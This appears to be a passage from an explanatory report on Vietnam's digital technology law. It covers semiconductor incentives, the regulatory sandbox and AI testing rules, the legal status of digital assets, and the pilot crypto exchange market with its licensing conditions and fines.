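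Article 39 makes the production of chip materials and equipment a specially favoured sector if they are on a ministerial list. Design firms can receive public money for training, research, trial production, equipment and technology. This money can come from local budgets or national funds, and the People's Councils set the conditions and amounts.

The same article allows manufacturing, packaging and testing projects to import used production lines that meet the ministry's criteria, although Vietnam normally restricts imports of old machinery. This may be the most practical concession in the chapter, because used lines cost much less than new ones and are good enough for many of the simpler chips in cars and household appliances. Companies must themselves show that they meet the criteria. In late 2025, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued technical lists and criteria under the law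 in Circulars 30, 32 and 33.

Article 40 gives direct suppliers of materials and components the same treatment as the chip plants they serve. For corporate tax incentives, however, suppliers must also qualify under the tax law. It covers supporting products for the electronics industry, including semiconductors, only if they are on a Government list and either were not yet made in Vietnam when the tax law took effect or meet European Union standards or their equivalent. A supplier of common chemicals could therefore get customs priority and a local grant but not the 10% tax rate. Makers of electronic devices that meet the ministry's criteria qualify more easily because the tax law names them directly.

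Foreign customers of export manufacturers in Vietnam often tell one factory to deliver its parts to another factory in the country. Article 40 also lets chip and electronics exporters treat such a delivery as an on-the-spot export and import, and protects the foreign customer from double taxation on the income.

### Chip plants and the law's part in them

The Prime Minister approved Vietnam's chip strategy in 2024, before Article 37 of the digital law, which requires such a strategy, took effect in 2026. *A Boost for Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing Enterprises*, from HKBAV, a Hong Kong business association in Vietnam, gives the 2050 targets as at least 300 design companies, three chip factories and 20 packaging and testing plants. These proportions are sensible because design needs little capital and Vietnam already has experience in packaging. Intel has run an assembly and testing plant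 in Ho Chi Minh City since 2010, and the American company Amkor opened one in Bac Ninh in 2023.

The largest grant for a chip factory also has a different legal basis. Vân Trang reported in *Semiconductor chip manufacturing enterprises are supported with up to VND10,000 billion* that on 19 February 2025 the National Assembly approved state support of up to VND 10 trillion (about $380 million) for the country's first chip factory. The factory must be in operation before 31 December 2030. The state-owned group Viettel began building a chip factory at Hoa Lac, near Hanoi, in January 2026. The semiconductor chapter had been in force for only about two weeks by then, so it is very unlikely to have prompted the project.

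Da Nang's main project also predates the chapter. According to VietnamPlus' *Exceptional incentives help Da Nang attract investment in AI*, the company VSAP LAB planned to open a combined laboratory and small advanced packaging plant there in January 2026, at a cost of VND 1.8 trillion ($68.8 million). Such a plant lets design companies test packaging before mass production. The project is far too small for special incentives under Decree 96, so local support matters more at this scale.

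No chip plant can yet be confidently credited to the 2025 law. This is unsurprising after less than a year, since companies choose sites and arrange finance long before they start building. Better early evidence would be provinces adopting grants, companies importing used production lines and new design firms opening. The law is most likely to have made a difference in these areas, because the big factories had other sources of support.

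### The programme to 2030

The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 840/QD-TTg 2026* (2026) sets targets for the whole digital technology industry in 2030:

- revenue of at least $300 billion, with average growth of at least 12% a year;
- yearly exports by Vietnamese digital companies of at least $55 billion, with average growth of at least 30%;
- 100,000 digital technology companies, at least five of them on a par with those of advanced countries;
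- more than 3 million workers;
- 16 to 20 digital technology zones and at least one shared high-performance computing centre.

The programme's targets for 2045 are at least ten Vietnamese companies at that international level and at least five new projects from the world's top technology organisations.

The spending priorities, which suggest where the Prime Minister sees gaps, include shared laboratories, facilities for testing chips and network equipment, and an existing training programme for semiconductor staff. The state will also help small companies pay for software and design tools, and will support Vietnamese companies that buy laboratories or technology businesses abroad.

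The export target is by far the hardest to meet. If the growth rate runs from 2025, Vietnamese companies would have to almost quadruple their exports in five years, from about $15 billion. Foreign-owned factories could generate most of the $300 billion in revenue, but that would not help meet the export target.

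## The sandbox and the digital asset chapter

The sandbox and the digital asset chapter both let products operate before Vietnam has full rules for them. The sandbox gives a company a temporary exemption from named rules so it can test a product. For digital assets, the law defines them and the Government is testing a whole market through a five-year pilot for crypto exchanges.

### Who can enter the sandbox

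Article 8 is a single sentence that lets organisations and companies run controlled tests if they follow this law and the law on science, technology and innovation. The working rules are in Decree 353, where the Government of Vietnam set four conditions, all of which a product must meet:

- It combines several digital technologies, or combines digital technology with a product or service from another field.
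- Current law does not cover its use or conflicts with it, so the company cannot launch it.
- The company has a plan to manage the risks and protect the people involved.
- The product is innovative and can bring real benefits.

The second condition probably excludes the most applicants. A product that is merely slow or expensive to certify does not qualify, because it already has a legal route to market.

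The provincial People's Committee decides on applications for tests within one province, and the ministry responsible for the field decides on those that cover two or more. A company can therefore influence who judges its application by choosing where to test, although a province must still consult the relevant ministries. The Prime Minister settles disputes over which body has authority. Data products follow the data law instead.

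The sandbox application has six parts: a request form, a test plan, an assessment of the effects on participants and others, a report on the product's novelty and commercial potential, a safety plan, and the technical details. The safety plan is the most demanding, since it must cover cybersecurity, complaints, compensation and what happens after the test ends. A small startup may need outside lawyers to write it.

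### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to test delivery robots on Da Nang's pavements, and traffic law has no category for them. It files a complete application on 4 January 2027, and the city takes all the time the decree allows.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The city confirms that the file is valid | 5 working days | 11 January 2027 |
| The city finishes its appraisal and, in this example, grants the permit the same day | 60 days from receiving the valid file | 5 March 2027 |
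| The company starts the test | 90 days from the permit | 3 June 2027 |
| The company applies for an extension | 60 days before the permit ends | 4 January 2030 |
| The city decides on the extension | 15 days before the permit ends | 18 February 2030 |
| The first permit ends | 3 years from the permit | 5 March 2030 |
| The extended permit ends | 3 years from the decision to extend | 18 February 2033 |

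The three years run from the date of the permit, so a company that takes the full 90 days to start has 90 fewer days for testing. The extension runs from the date of the decision to grant it, so the maximum is slightly less than six years.

The decree gives the authority 60 days to appraise a company's file but sets no deadline for issuing the permit afterwards. The company has 15 days to supply missing documents or answer questions, and the authority returns the file if the company misses that deadline.

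During the test, the company reports every six months. The authority inspects on site every six months, with at least five working days' notice for these regular visits. The authority can inspect at other times if it finds a risk.

If a robot injures someone, the city can suspend the test. The company then has 30 days to fix the problem or adopt a plan to fix it. If it does neither, the city ends the test early. The company needs written approval to restart, and the suspension does not count toward its testing time.

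The city can also end it early if the company gave false information, broke the terms of its permit or failed to start on time, or if a major incident causes irreparable damage. The company may also ask to stop.

The authority can also close the sandbox once permanent rules for pavement robots take effect, and the decree gives participants no extra time to adapt to them. The company is worse off if six years pass without a change to traffic law, because it then receives a certificate of completion but the decree gives it no right to keep operating. Test results are supposed to help state agencies decide whether to change the law, but the agencies have no obligation to act on them.

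### Exemption from liability

Decree 353 applies the exemptions in Article 22 of the science and innovation law to both the company and the authority that approved the test. Protecting officials may matter as much as protecting companies, because an official who could be punished for a failed test has a strong reason to refuse the permit.

An exempted company must still obey civil, data protection and consumer law, except for the provisions its permit names. It must also have a compensation plan, so a pedestrian injured by a robot should normally still be able to claim. Article 12(4) of the digital law also prohibits using fraud to obtain an exemption.

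Article 34 of the same law requires the state's industry database to list the products licensed for testing. If agencies keep it up to date, it should eventually show how many permits they grant and in which fields.

### The separate sandbox for AI

AI systems have their own testing rules in Article 21 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Testing under these rules can lower a company's own costs, while the robot company's results under Decree 353 mainly help the state write better rules. The authorities may use an AI company's test results to recognise a high-risk system's conformity assessment, and may waive or reduce the corresponding duties under the AI law.

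This is a sensible reward for testing, but whether it is justified depends on how closely the test resembles later use. Results from 500 adult volunteers are weak evidence about a system that children will use. The word "corresponding" gives the authorities grounds to limit any relief to what the company tested. Article 21 also provides for a fast-track appraisal, and Article 25 offers participants technical advice, risk assessment and safety testing.

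In October 2026 the Ministry of Science and Technology explained how these rules apply to Vietnamese generative AI. Ministry official Trần Anh Tú said that Decree 142 sets the conditions and procedure, according to Việt Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026). A province, a ministry or, in some cases, the Ministry of Public Security issues the certificate, which specifies the area, duration and scale of the test, the safety and data requirements, and any duties that the authority waives or adjusts.

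Tú stressed that the certificate is valid only for the trial and gives no automatic right to deploy the system afterwards. Participants must stay within the approved limits and are not exempt from all liability. A developer with good results will therefore still need to meet the AI Law's ordinary requirements before launch, unless the authorities have reduced them.

### What counts as a digital asset

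In Chapter V of the digital law, Article 46 defines a digital asset as property under the Civil Code that exists as digital data and that people create, issue, store, transfer and authenticate with digital technology. Article 47 divides these assets into three classes:

- Virtual assets can serve for exchange or investment.
- Crypto assets rely on cryptography, or technology with a similar function, to authenticate them when someone creates, issues, stores or transfers them.
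- Other digital assets are a remaining class for the Government to define.

The law defines virtual assets by their use and crypto assets by their technology, so the two classes overlap. Bitcoin appears to fit both. A sword in an online game that players can trade, but that exists only in the game company's database, is probably only a virtual asset. The difference matters because Article 48 provides for business conditions for crypto services but mentions none for virtual assets.

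Neither class includes securities, digital forms of official currency or other financial assets under civil and financial law. A company share recorded on a blockchain is therefore still governed by securities law. Stablecoins, privately issued tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, are harder to classify. Vietnam seems to treat them as crypto assets, since *Việt Nam restricts domestic access in pilot crypto market* (Việt Nam News, 2026) reports that exchanges will list the dollar stablecoins USDT and USDC alongside Bitcoin.

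### What property status changes

Before this law, it was unclear whether bitcoin was property. In 2017 a court in Ben Tre province cancelled a bitcoin trader's tax bill because the tax office then had no legal basis for treating bitcoin as taxable goods.

Owners can now rely more confidently on ordinary property rules to recover stolen digital assets, leave them to heirs and divide them in a divorce. Creditors and tax officials can also treat these assets as part of a person's wealth. Bitcoin still does not count as money, however, and shops cannot lawfully accept it as payment.

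Owners must also be able to prove that an asset is theirs. Article 48 leaves the rules on establishing ownership to the Government, along with those on issuing, storing and transferring digital assets, the rights of the parties, security, money laundering and inspections. If an exchange kept its customers' coins in one common wallet and went bankrupt, the customers would want the coins back as their own property, while other creditors would want a share of them. Chapter V does not settle whose claim would prevail.

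So far the Government's rules mostly concern crypto. Owners of other digital assets have gained a legal status, but there is little detail about how it works.

### The crypto market pilot

The Government started the pilot with Resolution 05 on 9 September 2025, almost four months before the law's definitions took effect. The pilot runs for five years and covers issuing and trading crypto assets and providing related services.

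Only a Vietnamese company can run an exchange. It needs paid-in capital of at least VND 10 trillion (about $380 million), more than a chip plant must invest to qualify for special incentives. Institutions must contribute at least 65% of the capital, and more than 35% must come from at least two banks, securities companies, fund managers, insurers or technology companies. Foreign investors may own up to 49%. The exchange must also keep its servers in Vietnam and meet Level 4, the second-highest on the country's information security scale.

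Foreign investors may trade freely on licensed exchanges, but Vietnamese investors may join only if they already own crypto assets. All trading is in Vietnamese dong.

Under the pilot, Vietnamese companies may also issue new crypto assets, but only to foreign investors. They must back each issue with audited real assets, such as property or commodities, but not with securities or currencies.

Resolution 05 applies the tax rules for securities until crypto has its own. Under those rules, an individual pays 0.1% of the value of each sale, even when selling at a loss. The tax is easy to collect because the exchange can deduct it, but it costs frequent traders more than people who buy and hold.

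### Licences and trading by late 2026

The State Securities Commission, which supervises the market, began accepting applications in January 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Vietnam Law on Digital Technology Industry*. Việt Nam News' *Vietnamese investors await licensed digital asset exchange* (2026) reports that five companies had passed the first review by late August: VIX, Lộc Phát Vietnam, Vietnam Prosperity, Techcom and Vietnam Digital Assets. They had approval in principle but still had to complete their capital, security and operating procedures.

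Two of them had made visible progress by autumn. Báo Chính phủ's *CAEX hoàn tất thẩm định an toàn hệ thống thông tin* (2026) reports that Vietnam Prosperity's exchange company, CAEX, passed its Level 4 security appraisal in October. Techcom's company, TCEX, raised its capital to the VND 10 trillion minimum in November, according to Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *TCEX hoàn tất tăng vốn lên 10.000 tỷ đồng* (2026). By mid-November, 14 months into the pilot, there was still no sign of a licensed exchange open for trading.

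People in Vietnam already trade a lot of crypto. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam ranks second in Southeast Asia in cryptocurrencies* (2026) puts the country's market at $122.2 billion from July 2025 to June 2026, second to Singapore in Southeast Asia. Vietnam had no licensed exchange open, so this trade must have gone through foreign platforms and other unlicensed channels.

The Government has introduced fines to move trading onto licensed platforms. Decree 284, which took effect on 1 September 2026 (Mai Phương, *Từ 1.9, nhà đầu tư cá nhân giao dịch tài sản*, 2026), allows fines of up to VND 50 million for domestic investors who trade on unlicensed platforms. That is about $1,900 (Việt Nam News, *Việt Nam fines crypto traders up to $1,900 for using unlicensed platforms*, 2026).

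Investors do not face these fines yet, because they have no licensed platform to move to. Tô Trần Hòa, an official at the securities commission, said they will have six months to move once the first exchange launches, but under Resolution 05 the six months start when the first licence is issued. If the exchange opens several months after getting its licence, investors could have much less time than Hòa suggested.

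Owners may keep their coins in personal wallets but must use a licensed provider to buy or sell them.

The Ministry of Finance has also written disclosure rules for exchanges, which take effect on 18 December 2026. Việt Nam News' *Ministry issues new rules for crypto-asset market* (2026) reports that exchanges must announce listings and delistings seven days ahead, publish daily trading figures and report technical incidents to the authorities within 24 hours. Issuers must publish a prospectus before an offering and report every six months on whether they have met the commitments in it. These duties resemble those of a stock exchange and its listed companies, which fits the choice of regulator.

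### The grey list and the entry conditions

One official aim of the pilot is to help Vietnam leave the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards against money laundering. The FATF put Vietnam on the list in June 2023. It monitors listed countries more closely, and their banks may face extra checks on international payments. Vietnam's action plan for leaving the list includes regulating virtual assets and the companies that deal in them.

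The law and the pilot supply the rules Vietnam lacked. But the FATF also looks at whether rules work in practice, which is difficult to show before any licensed exchange is operating. The delay in licensing may therefore hold back the goal the strict conditions are meant to serve.

The capital requirement is the easiest condition to criticise because it is more than three times the VND 3 trillion that Vietnam requires of a commercial bank, and it shuts out the kind of startup that other parts of the law support. The argument for it is that an exchange holds customers' assets and needs money to repay them if something goes wrong. Five companies have passed the first review, so the requirement is not prohibitive for large financial groups. But the security standard and clear rules on holding customers' coins would do more than capital to prevent theft and fraud, and a lower minimum combined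 with strict custody rules might protect customers just as well.

The restriction on Vietnamese investors is harder to defend because it gives beginners a reason to start on the foreign platforms that the Government wants them to leave. A person who owns no crypto can buy some on a foreign platform today, with little risk of a fine, and may then qualify for a licensed exchange later. Hòa describes the market as "open but controlled" and says it must develop gradually because the risks are high. Keeping newcomers out does limit how many people can lose money at the start.

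Whether experienced traders will move to licensed exchanges is also uncertain. Foreign platforms may offer more coins and lower fees, and a $1,900 fine is small for someone who trades large sums. Licensed exchanges can offer legal protection and an easy way to trade in dong, which may be enough for cautious investors. This can be tested only once the pilot's first exchange opens.
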